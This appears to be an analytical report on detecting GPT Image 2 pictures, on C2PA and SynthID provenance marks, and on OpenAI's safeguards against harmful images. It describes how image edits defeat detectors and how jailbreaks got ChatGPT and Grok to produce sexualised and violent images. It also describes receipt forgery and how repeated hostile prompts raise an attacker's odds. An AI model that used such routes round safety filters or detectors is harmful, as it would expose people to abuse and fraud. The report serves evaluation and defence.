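Detectors that do well on older generators do much worse on GPT Image 2. Zhang and colleagues tested four recent detectors that had scored between 91% and 98% on two standard test sets. They used 726 GPT Image 2 pictures and 726 real ones, and shrank, recompressed and slightly blurred every file to imitate online sharing. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 83%. The weakest detector, PGC, did worse than guessing on natural scenes, where it labeled 80.6% of the real photographs as generated and missed 61.1% of the GPT Image 2 pictures.

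Wang and colleagues ran a larger test, using their 6,109 generated documents and designs and 5,986 real ones. In the table, recall is the share of generated pictures a detector catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of real pictures it wrongly flags.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| CNNSpot | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| SPAI | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| FreqNet | 16.7% | 0.8% |
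| Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose AI model | 59.2% | 10.4% |
| NPR | 81.2% | 3.2% |

UnivFD, CNNSpot, SPAI and FreqNet classified nearly every image as real. NPR did well overall but caught almost none of the 1,000 generated tables, so it must have caught about 97% of the other generated images. Qwen3.5-27B caught 85% of the generated receipts but only 7% of the tables, and it misclassified a third of the genuine commercial posters as generated. GPT Image 2 had made those receipts from scratch, which may explain why Qwen3.5-27B could recognise most of them when people failed to spot a few changed digits on a real receipt.

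*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on fakes that have already circulated. It contains 600 generated or edited pictures from news sites, fact-checkers and social media, along with 638 photographs of similar subjects. The researchers often couldn't tell which model had made a fake, so the results apply to fakes in general rather than to any one model.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, was the best of the 24 detectors. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% on average and wrongly flagged 12%. One of them, PE-518, had averaged 95% on eight other benchmarks but scored 61% here, where chance is 50%.

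### Why new generators and altered files cause trouble

Most detectors are trained on photographs and generated pictures, and learn whatever separates the two. Often that is a faint pattern in the pixels. For example, when a generator enlarges its compressed version of a picture, neighbouring pixels come to depend on one another in a way that they don't in a photograph. The NPR detector checks for this pattern.

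A new generator may enlarge pictures differently and leave a pattern that wasn't in the detector's training data. If the software finds none of the traces it was trained to detect, it will tend to label the picture "real". *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that the detector B-Free scores 98.9 out of 100 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early open model, but 72.1 on GPT Image 2. It scores 60.2 on the older GPT Image 1.5, so a more advanced generator doesn't always mean a lower score.

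Developers can retrain a detector on images from the new generator. Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector on half of their dataset and got 88% to 95% accuracy on the GPT Image 2 pictures in the other half, depending on the type of picture. Developers might have to retrain again for later models, because OpenAI says Images 2.5 is more realistic than Images 2.0.

Altering a file can remove traces that the software would otherwise detect. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. When Wang and colleagues compressed their pictures as JPEGs at a quality of 65 out of 100, NPR's recall dropped to nearly zero in all six categories. Part of NPR's earlier success may have come from the file format, since all the generated pictures were PNGs and some of the real ones were JPEGs.

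Sharing pictures online can change their files in the same way. X recompresses pictures and strips their C2PA metadata, the signed record of how an image was made. About three quarters of the pictures that Zewde and colleagues collected did not match any of the three sizes they regard as standard for GPT Image 2. They attribute this to X's processing, although the model can also produce other sizes.

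People can also edit generated pictures to fool a detector. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned advice from public websites into 156 small programs that adjust colours, resize pictures or imitate the effects of a camera. They tested the programs on 105 generated pictures, 21 of them from GPT Image 2. The main results combine all five generators, so they don't show how easily GPT Image 2's pictures escape detection.

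Before any processing, the six detectors caught between 48 and 101 of the 105 pictures. The most effective single program then made them miss between 25% and 100% of the pictures they had caught. Most programs had average success rates between 3% and 23%. An attempt counted as successful if any of up to five settings worked, so a forger would usually need several tries. A marketplace that uses a detector on customers' photographs should therefore avoid showing them the verdict, because they could keep altering a picture until it passes.

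High recall alone is a poor reason to buy a detector. FakeVLM caught 101 of the 105 pictures in the test by Li and colleagues, the best result of the six detectors. But that test used only generated pictures, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In the test by Yu and colleagues, FakeVLM labeled half of the real photographs as fake.

### What an alert is worth

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures from readers and 50 of them are generated. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 45 of the 50 generated pictures and about 48 of the 950 photographs. Slightly more than half of the flagged pictures are therefore real photographs, which an editor would lose by rejecting everything the detector flags.

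The share of alerts that are right is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is the recall, f the false alarm rate and p the share of pictures that are generated. With the newspaper's numbers, this gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%. If half the pictures were generated, the same detector would be right in 95% of its alerts. An insurer that runs the software only on claims it already finds suspicious will therefore get more trustworthy alerts than one that runs it on every claim.

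The next table applies measured rates to the same 1,000 pictures. NPR's rates come from the unaltered files in TextRich, and the other three detectors' rates come from the circulating fakes in WildAIGC-Bench.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 30 | 15 | 67% |
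| NPR | 81.2% | 3.2% | 41 | 30 | 58% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 33 | 471 | 7% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gives the most trustworthy alerts, although it misses 20 of the 50 fakes. When most of the pictures are real, a low false alarm rate matters more than high recall, at least if each alert takes somebody time to check. At ten minutes per check, FakeVLM's 504 alerts would take 84 hours and Gemini's 45 would take 7.5 hours.

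### Checking a doubtful picture

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted a generated picture showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services, as Kamali and colleagues recount. This was sensible, since ignoring a real collapse would have been far worse. Most people judging a picture can't send an inspector, but they can still work through the same kind of evidence.

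Someone checking a picture looks for the first account that posted it and asks who took it, where and when. A photographer can usually supply the original file and the frames taken before and after it. Extra pictures are weaker evidence than they used to be, because image models can now keep a person or place consistent across a series. Wu and colleagues warn against treating several matching pictures as independent confirmation. The original file may also carry C2PA metadata or an invisible SynthID watermark, which copies can lose.

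**Earlier copies.** A reverse image search can turn up the original of an edited photograph. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which somebody submitted an edited picture as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. The edit removed two parked vehicles and left almost everything else the same, so a person who saw only the edited version would have had little reason to doubt it. A search may also show that a picture is a real photograph of a different event, in which case the claim attached to it is false even though nothing in the picture was generated.

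An image can be checked against its context. If a railway bridge had really collapsed, other people would have photographed it and the railway would know about it. Yu and colleagues tested AI models on a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi K3 rejected it, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the light and the terrain looked right.

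Keeping the whole post, including its caption and any watermark, also helps. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 fakes out of the posts or collages around them, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall fell from 62% to 34%.

The best context for judging a document is the other records that should agree with it. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan reviewers 134 bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The reviewers didn't know that AI agents had changed the name, address and account details in all of them. They identified a real sign of forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgements, and each time it was numbers that didn't match, such as two different account numbers in one statement.

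The reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had those too. There were only three reviewers, and the agents edited PDFs directly instead of using an image model. Still, GPT Image 2 can produce equally convincing layouts, so comparing the numbers is better than judging by appearance. When money is involved, the checker should confirm the transaction with the bank or shop, using contact details that don't come from the document.

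**Physical consistency.** Zooming in is worthwhile only at this stage. Shadows should fall in compatible directions, reflections should match the objects in front of them, and hands should grip what they hold. GPT Image 2 still makes such mistakes, as its poor benchmark results for anatomy and contact between objects suggest. A clear physical impossibility is good evidence that somebody generated or edited the picture, but a picture without one may still be generated, since its maker could have generated ten and posted the best.

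Several familiar signs of a generated image no longer help much. Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each generator, and their results for OpenAI's 2025 model show how much had changed before GPT Image 2 came out.

| Old giveaway | Why it is no longer reliable |
|---|---|
| Garbled or misspelled words | GPT Image 2 usually gets large text right, though tiny lettering can still fail |
| Too many teeth, or misshapen ones | None in the 100 faces from OpenAI's 2025 model |
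| Strange patterns on the skin | None in those 100 faces |
| Hair that merges with the skin | In at most a fifth of those faces |
| A face that changes from one picture to the next | Thinking mode can keep a character consistent across a series |

Overly smooth hair was more common, appearing in a fifth to a half of the faces from OpenAI's model. But beauty filters and phone cameras also smooth hair, so smooth hair is only a reason to examine an image more closely.

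**Software.** The checker runs a detector last and should use the least compressed copy of the file they can find. An alert adds to the evidence from the earlier steps. A verdict of "real" adds very little, and so does agreement between several detectors, because they often fail on the same pictures. For 37% of the fakes that Yu and colleagues tested, at least three quarters of the detectors gave a verdict of "real".

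Tan and colleagues found that the four AI models in their study tended to make the same mistakes, while people mostly made different ones. If there is time for only one more opinion after an AI model has judged a picture, a person should give it.

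## Checking an image's origin with metadata and watermarks

Anyone can now upload a picture to OpenAI Verify or Google's SynthID Detector to check it for the marks that OpenAI deliberately adds to its images. If the tool finds one, an OpenAI model very probably made or edited the picture. If it finds nothing, the picture may still be AI-generated, because marks get lost and many image generators add none. These tools differ from detectors that look for traces a generator leaves by accident.

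### A signed record inside the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a group of software companies, camera makers, news organisations and online platforms. It maintains an open standard for recording where a file came from. The record, called Content Credentials, can show which tool made or edited a picture and when.

When a generator finishes a picture, its software computes a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint of the image data. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a private key that only the company holds. To check the file, another program verifies the signature with the matching public key and recomputes the hash. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

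The signature shows who issued the record, but not whether the picture is truthful or whether it was generated. Cameras use the same standard. Google's Pixel 10 phones, for example, attach Content Credentials to ordinary photographs, so a checker has to look at what the record contains.

The record is also easy to lose because it is stored alongside the pixels, not in them. A screenshot creates a new file that looks the same but has no record. Resizing a picture, converting it or uploading it to a website can also remove the record, even if nobody means to hide the picture's origin.

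### A pattern in the pixels

An invisible watermark changes an image's pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it can copy the watermark too.

A simplified example shows how such a faint mark can survive. Suppose a generator makes each pixel one step brighter or darker, on a scale from 0 to 255, according to a secret pattern of +1s and −1s. The detector knows the pattern and calculates

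score = (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ) / n

where s is the +1 or −1 for each pixel, v is the pixel's brightness minus the picture's average, and n is the number of pixels. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the score is close to 0. In a marked one, it is close to 1.

The typical chance variation in the score is σ / √n, where σ measures how much brightness varies across the picture and n is the number of pixels. With σ at 50 and a million pixels, the variation is 0.05, so a score of 1 stands out. Cropping to a quarter of the picture raises it only to 0.1. In a crop of 50 by 50 pixels, it is 1, and the detector can no longer distinguish the mark from chance. Real systems such as SynthID are more sophisticated and must also handle resizing, but they have the same problem when little of the picture is left.

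A watermark usually carries less information than a C2PA record. In the sample result in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the C2PA entry includes an issuer, a model and a time. The SynthID entries include neither a model nor a time, even when the tool has detected a watermark.

### What OpenAI added, and when

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in 2024, with DALL·E 3. On 21 April 2026, it announced that it would continue to do so for Images 2.0 and would add an "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific watermark", which it didn't name. OpenAI also had internal tools to help assess whether its products had made a particular image, but the public couldn't use them.

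Four weeks later, on 19 May, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API would carry SynthID, a watermark Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. OpenAI also released a preview of its public checking tool and joined the C2PA Conformance Program. According to Weatherbed's report for The Verge, *OpenAI says it's getting serious about AI detection and labeling* (2026), the programme gives assurance that products follow the C2PA specification and meet its security requirements.

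OpenAI has not said whether the watermark it announced in April was already SynthID. If it wasn't, pictures from GPT Image 2's first four weeks may carry a watermark that the public tools can't read. So if a picture was already online in early May, a negative result is especially weak evidence that it wasn't made with GPT Image 2.

Images from later models also carry both marks. In the API, however, OpenAI excludes models "planned for imminent deprecation", such as gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. Its November help page doesn't say whether gpt-image-2, which closes in February, is in that group. Coverage on Microsoft's Azure cloud varies by model, and OpenAI tells customers to ask Microsoft. Developers who rely on the marks can test for them by generating a new image through their own supplier and checking the unmodified file.

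### How to check a picture

The best file to check first is the original, or the least altered copy available. OpenAI Verify accepts one image, audio file or PDF at a time and looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks, but only those from OpenAI. The company says it doesn't use uploads for training or store them unless the law requires it.

SynthID Detector is more useful when nobody knows which company's model might have made the picture. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reported that Google opened it to the public on 7 October after more than a year of limited testing. It reads SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Users have to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google has said the tool can highlight the parts of an image that carry the watermark, which would help when someone has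 edited only part of a photograph.

Google's Gemini assistant is a poorer way to check whether a picture came from ChatGPT, because according to Simons the only SynthID watermarks it recognises are those from Google's own tools. It may still find OpenAI's C2PA record (Content Credentials), since Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* announced in May that Gemini would read these too.

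Developers can run the same check as OpenAI Verify through the Content Provenance API, which gives more detail. These are the possible answers for an image:

| Answer | What it means |
|---|---|
| C2PA detected | OpenAI issued a trusted or valid record that includes an AI-generation step |
| C2PA not detected, but another issuer appears | The record may come from a camera, an editing program or another company's generator |
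| C2PA record invalid | The record failed the check and is not reliable evidence |
| C2PA record not present | The file never had a record, or has lost it |
| SynthID detected | The pixels contain a watermark that the tool recognises |
| SynthID not detected | The tool found no such watermark, but the picture may still be generated |

The C2PA and SynthID results can differ. In OpenAI's sample result, the tool finds a trusted C2PA record from 27 July 2026 but no SynthID watermark. Either one, if reliable, is enough to link the picture to OpenAI.

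The sample metadata lists the model only as "gpt-image", which doesn't distinguish GPT Image 2 from OpenAI's other image models. The generation time can rule out models released later. For example, a picture generated in July can't have come from Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September. Neither the metadata nor the watermark identifies the user or contains the prompt.

A positive result also doesn't show how much of the picture is artificial. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) reported that in May, OpenAI told users that a picture with either mark "was generated by OpenAI tools" and that errors were rare, without giving a rate. By November, OpenAI said only that one of its tools had "likely processed" the file. The newer wording is better because someone who asks ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph may get back a marked picture of a real event.

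Simons's claim that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file is too strong for the same reason. Someone could even run an embarrassing but genuine photograph through an AI editor, then use the watermark to dismiss it as fake. An earlier copy without the watermark would help show what the editor changed.

Checks through OpenAI's API are free but strictly limited. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers can apply for higher limits, while OpenAI currently excludes commercial fraud prevention. An insurer with thousands of claims may therefore need another service. Google has launched one for businesses, initially with selected partners, and lists detecting insurance fraud among its uses.

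### A picture without a mark may still be generated

OpenAI warns developers that a negative result doesn't prove a person made the image. The image may predate the marks, have lost them, or come from another company's model. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* noted that many publicly available models still add no watermark.

Suppose, for illustration, that a newspaper receives 100 doubtful pictures, 40 of them generated. OpenAI's models made 20 of those, and 12 still carry a readable mark. OpenAI Verify finds the 12, leaving 88 pictures, of which 28 are generated. Each remaining picture has about a 32% chance of being generated, compared with 40% before the check. The drop will be small whenever most of the generated pictures have no readable mark from OpenAI.

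Evidence that a picture is a photograph has to come from somewhere else, such as the photographer's original file. A valid C2PA record from a camera can show that the file is an unaltered original. But it doesn't prove that the caption is true, and a camera can photograph a generated picture on a screen.

### How well the marks survive

Independent evidence on C2PA metadata is discouraging. Weatherbed wrote that it had done little to help people reliably identify OpenAI's deepfakes online, partly because some platforms accidentally remove it during uploads. When Zewde and colleagues collected GPT Image 2 pictures from X, they found that X strips the metadata. Neither source measured how often platforms keep it, so there is no basis for assuming that a typical picture on social media still has it.

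Some platforms are starting to use the records. Google said in May that Instagram would label photographs that carry Content Credentials from cameras, including those in Pixel phones. The labels should help people identify real photographs, but a platform that reads camera records won't necessarily preserve or display the records in generated pictures.

SynthID seems to work better than C2PA in practice. Weatherbed had seen fact-checkers and media agencies use it more reliably, though she called this anecdotal. In May, Indicator, a publication about online deception, cautioned that websites already claimed to remove the watermark. Ars Technica reported similar claims from hobbyists, but Google said none of their methods worked. Sellers' claims and Google's denial are both weak evidence, since each side has a product to promote.

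OpenAI says on its help page that SynthID watermarks are designed to withstand common changes, which can include light edits and screenshots, but that heavy cropping and compression can make them undetectable. It also lists screenshots among the changes that may make signals harder to find, so a watermark may not survive one.

Publishers who want to keep the marks can test their own process by preparing and publishing ten generated pictures as usual, then downloading the published copies and checking them. Even if all ten still have a mark, the true loss rate could be as high as about one in four, because a process that loses the marks on 26% of pictures would still preserve them on all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test is particularly important for posters finished in layout software and for edits composited into an original photograph, since the exported file may lose the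 C2PA record and contain only part of the watermarked picture.

### Legal duties to mark generated images

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The extension covered Images 2.0, which was released in April.

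Systems that entered the market on or after 2 August had no grace period, according to ComplianceHub. Those systems should include Images 2.5 and 2.6, unless regulators treat them as updates to an older system. The distinction no longer matters for new pictures, because both deadlines have passed. Most of the Act's transparency duties had applied since August, although BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* presented the duties as a whole as new on 2 December.

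The Act covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems there, so being a US company doesn't exempt OpenAI. whyaiman's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force* reports that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI announced its support on 11 June, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists it as a signatory to the section for providers. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's measures include digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark that is difficult to remove. OpenAI's combination of C2PA and SynthID closely matches that description. Signing the code doesn't prove that every product complies, and the gaps in OpenAI's API coverage are worth watching now that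 the last deadline has passed.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law requires providers to offer a free public detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in each generated image, and offer users a visible label. OpenAI Verify and the company's two hidden marks appear to address the first two requirements.

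It is less clear whether OpenAI's visible label is good enough. In August, OpenAI told users who wanted a label to request it in the prompt, for example with "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image." The image model then has to draw the label correctly, so users should check it like any other text in the picture.

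## Judging how well OpenAI's safeguards block harmful images

In OpenAI's own tests, fewer than 2% of prompts written to break its rules would have shown a ChatGPT Images 2.0 user a forbidden picture. Outside researchers have still gotten ChatGPT to produce violent and sexual pictures, and GPT Image 2 rarely refuses to make pictures that look innocent but help someone do harm. OpenAI has not published how often its safeguards block legitimate requests.

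### The checks before and after generation

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to show him badly injured. OpenAI says its software can stop this at three points.

First, safety classifiers check the request, and ChatGPT refuses it if they find a breach of the content policy. But the wording may not show whether a request is harmful. For example, "Make him look as if he lost the fight" could come from a bully or a film make-up artist.

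The safety reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, runs next. In this example, it would receive both the photograph and the instruction and could block the job before generation starts.

If the image is generated, the same safety model checks it before the user can see it. This final check matters because a harmless prompt can accidentally produce a gory image, and users can also word a prompt carefully to get one.

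For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts to its list of safeguards, to catch malicious edits. A portrait and an instruction about clothing can each be harmless alone but abusive together. The April safety model also received both pictures and prompts, but OpenAI didn't describe a joint analysis then.

OpenAI also reviews activity after the fact. The Next Web reported that the company emphasized "ongoing monitoring" at the launch briefing. Monitoring can lead to an account's suspension, and watermarks can help trace a picture, but neither can remove a copy that someone has already saved.

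### What the April test found

To test these checks, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. It generated the pictures, had an AI grader judge each one ten times, and used the consensus. For each picture the grader found to violate the policy, OpenAI worked out whether the prompt check or the image check would have caught it.

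| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating images caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
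| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The modes look equally safe in the last row, but they get there differently. The share of attempts that end in an unsafe picture is

v × (1 − r)

where v is the share of generated images that violate the policy and r is the recall of the filters, the share of violating images they catch. That gives 0.220 × 0.0394, or 0.87%, for Instant mode and 0.0668 × 0.125, or 0.84%, for Thinking mode. One more missed picture in Instant mode would have changed its rate by about as much as the whole difference between the two.

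Thinking mode produces fewer violating images than Instant mode because OpenAI trained its reasoning model to turn hostile requests into safe ones. For example, a request for a gruesome battlefield might produce an image of soldiers resting under a grey sky. But when a violating image appears, the filters miss it about three times as often as in Instant mode.

OpenAI doesn't explain the lower recall. The reasoning model has probably already made the blatant requests harmless, so a larger share of the remaining violations are subtle and hard for any filter to spot. The prompt check's recall drops the most, from 77% to 48%, which fits that explanation.

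Thinking mode therefore relies heavily on the reasoning model to prevent forbidden images from being drawn. If someone got Thinking mode to draw them as often as Instant mode does, and the filters still caught only 87.5%, about 2.8% of attempts would get an unsafe image past the filters.

Running two checks is worthwhile because the prompt check caught many of the violating pictures that the image check missed. It caught 60 of 87 in Instant mode and 49 of 107 in Thinking mode.

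### What the test can't tell

OpenAI wrote the prompts, ran the filters and supplied the grader. The grader's mistakes matter most, because a harmful picture that it wrongly passes counts as safe. Grading a picture ten times reduces random mistakes, but if the grader tends to miss a certain kind of harm, it may well be wrong all ten times.

Small grading errors could change the result a lot. The grader passed 2,427 of the Instant mode pictures. If 1% of those were really violations and the filters missed them too, the number of unsafe pictures would rise from 27 to about 51. OpenAI doesn't report how often people agreed with the grader. It also counts mild and severe violations equally, and doesn't report how serious the 27 were.

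The larger number of Thinking mode images comes from repeated prompts, which add less information than new ones would. The first run of 3,112 prompts produced too few violations to measure recall, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again until it had enough.

The 0.87% failure rate can't be applied to everyday use either, because most people ask for things like birthday cards and product shots. Multiplying it by the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in November would give a meaningless figure of about 35 million unsafe images a week. If we assume, purely for illustration, that one image in 10,000 came from a prompt as hostile as those in the test, and that the same failure rate applied, the number would be about 3,500 a week. Nobody can make a serious estimate until OpenAI publishes the real share of such prompts.

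### Why the September figure is higher

When OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September, it used Images 2.0 as the baseline for a new safety table. In that table, 1.64% of the hostile prompts led to an unsafe picture with Images 2.0, almost twice the April rate, but the increase doesn't show that the safeguards had got worse.

OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the September test used or whether they were the same ones as in April. In April, it sorted generated images and calculated what the filters would have caught, but in September it sorted prompts by whether they led to a safe image, an unsafe image or a block. The grader and the filters may also have changed between the two tests.

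OpenAI also doesn't confirm which mode it used for the September baseline, but it was probably Instant mode. About 75% of the September prompts gave a safe picture with Images 2.0, and OpenAI classed the pictures from the other 25% as unsafe, whether or not they were blocked. That 25% is close to the 22% of violating images in Instant mode and far from the 7% in Thinking mode.

The September figures are better for comparing Images 2.0 with its successors because all three models got the same prompts. Overall, Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of prompts and Flare for 1.41%.

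| Category | Images 2.0, safe picture | Images 2.0, blocked | Images 2.0, unsafe picture shown | Sunburst 2.5, unsafe picture shown | Flare 2.5, unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
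| Self-harm | 76.2% | 22.3% | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 75.4% | 22.0% | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

None of the differences in how often the models showed unsafe pictures was statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts on which two models had different outcomes, and there are few of those because failures are so rare. For example, the extremism percentages would fit a set of exactly 39 prompts. If so, the apparent improvement from 2.56% to zero is a difference of one picture.

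The newer models produced safe pictures significantly more often, 77.0% of the time for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without correcting for their number, so about three would look significant by chance. It found 12 significant differences, all in the shares of safe pictures and blocks, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

Images 2.0 relied most on its filters for sexual prompts. It seldom made a safe picture in response, and the filters blocked all but about one in 43 of the unsafe cases. For prompts about wrongdoing, the model usually made something safe, but about one in five of the unsafe cases got through. An image that helps with a crime can look ordinary, which makes it harder to recognize than nudity.

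The table gives no separate failure rate for deepfakes, a danger that OpenAI itself linked to the model's realism. OpenAI put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "Other", together with religious satire, attempts to get round the safeguards and several unrelated topics. The table also has no separate row for images of minors, although OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for them.

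Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs, which can be harmful as a whole even when each frame looks harmless. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists a separate system card for that release.

### The biology assessment

OpenAI also checks its models for risks of severe harm under its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In April, OpenAI saw no evidence that Images 2.0 posed a meaningful risk of cyberattacks or self-improvement, because an image model can't write and run code in a way that would matter for either.

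The results for biology were less clear. OpenAI's testers tried to get pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert reviewed them. In "limited cases", the expert judged a picture accurate enough that it might help. OpenAI doesn't say how many such cases there were or how many pictures the expert reviewed.

OpenAI responded by applying the protections it uses for models with high capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the safety reasoning model applies this version to all of the image model's inputs and outputs. More capable reasoning models and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some accounts as a result.

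OpenAI tested the safety model on 772 images in this risk category and found its recall and precision comparable to those of the similar system for text. Precision is the share of flagged images that are dangerous. OpenAI published neither number, so an outsider would need the text system's results to interpret the comparison. Measuring precision also requires harmless images that the safety model might flag by mistake, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 772 were harmless.

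In September, OpenAI reported that neither Images 2.5 model reached its "High" threshold for biology or cyberattacks. This is compatible with the April finding. For the September test, OpenAI gave the image models questions from its language model evaluations, had them draw their reasoning and final answer in a picture, and graded the answer. This tested the models' knowledge and reasoning, while the April expert judged whether a picture would be useful to a beginner. A model could do poorly on hard questions and still draw a clear diagram of something dangerous.

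OpenAI kept the stricter protections for Images 2.5 anyway, as a precaution. That seems sensible, since blocking a biology infographic unnecessarily does far less damage than producing a useful guide to making a toxin.

### Outside tests and reported misuse

Independent results are less favorable. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested 11 image generators on requests for pictures that serve a harmful purpose without looking overtly harmful. GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, but it still refused only 5.38% of the requests. GPT Image 1.5 refused 3.59%.

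GPT Image 2 also followed these prompts more closely than its rivals, which makes a missed refusal more serious. The qualities that make the model good at posters and forms also help it produce harmful images, and 94.62% of its results scored above 4 on the benchmark's measure of how far a picture achieves the harmful aim.

These figures don't conflict with the 99% rate of safe outcomes in OpenAI's April test. OpenAI counted pictures that its own grader flagged as violations, and a grader that checks for blood or nudity may not flag a forged receipt. Researchers have used GPT Image 2 to forge receipts in bulk, so the safeguards evidently don't reliably stop this kind of forgery.

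Better instructions for the filters might help. *FVH-Bench* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 at detecting such pictures with a general safety policy and 90.8 with the paper's own method, which splits the judgement into separate conditions. A filter that works well on the benchmark's pictures could still be too strict or too slow for a product with millions of users.

The safeguards have also failed to block plainly forbidden pictures. In June 2026, the AI security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images of AI-generated adults, according to *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by Capital FM. Mindgard had earlier created nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made another way. After the June findings, OpenAI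 added safeguards and continued to monitor the problem.

The report names ChatGPT but not the image model, though GPT Image 2 was OpenAI's newest image model at the time. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that the prompt also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok, so the weakness was not unique to OpenAI.

An attacker can succeed even when the safeguards rarely fail. If every hostile prompt had an independent 0.87% chance of success, someone who tried 100 of them would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one unsafe image (1 − 0.9913¹⁰⁰). Real attackers also learn from their failures and can reuse and share any wording that works, and a fixed set of test prompts can't measure the effect of this.

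Harm outside a test is much harder to connect with GPT Image 2. Wu and colleagues, for example, cite fake notices and identity documents but don't link them to this model. But circulating fakes are often hard to trace to a generator, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

OpenAI's September table doesn't show how well GPT Image 2 blocks false news pictures. It has a political row, but OpenAI doesn't define the category, and a convincing picture of a flood that never happened might not count as political. In December 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims and got a picture for every one. OpenAI's filters are different, so GPT Image 2 might do better or worse. An editor could test it by running a few dozen debunked claims through the model and keeping the results private.

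### When the safeguards block harmless requests

To judge a filter fairly, you need to know how often it blocks harmless requests as well as its recall, because a filter that blocked every picture would have perfect recall but be useless. OpenAI doesn't give the rate of blocked harmless requests for either Images 2.0 or Images 2.5.

Its main safety score can't reveal the problem either. OpenAI counts a picture as safe if the grader found no violation or the filters blocked it. A harmless picture that the filters wrongly block therefore counts as a success, and making the filters stricter can raise the score but never lower it.

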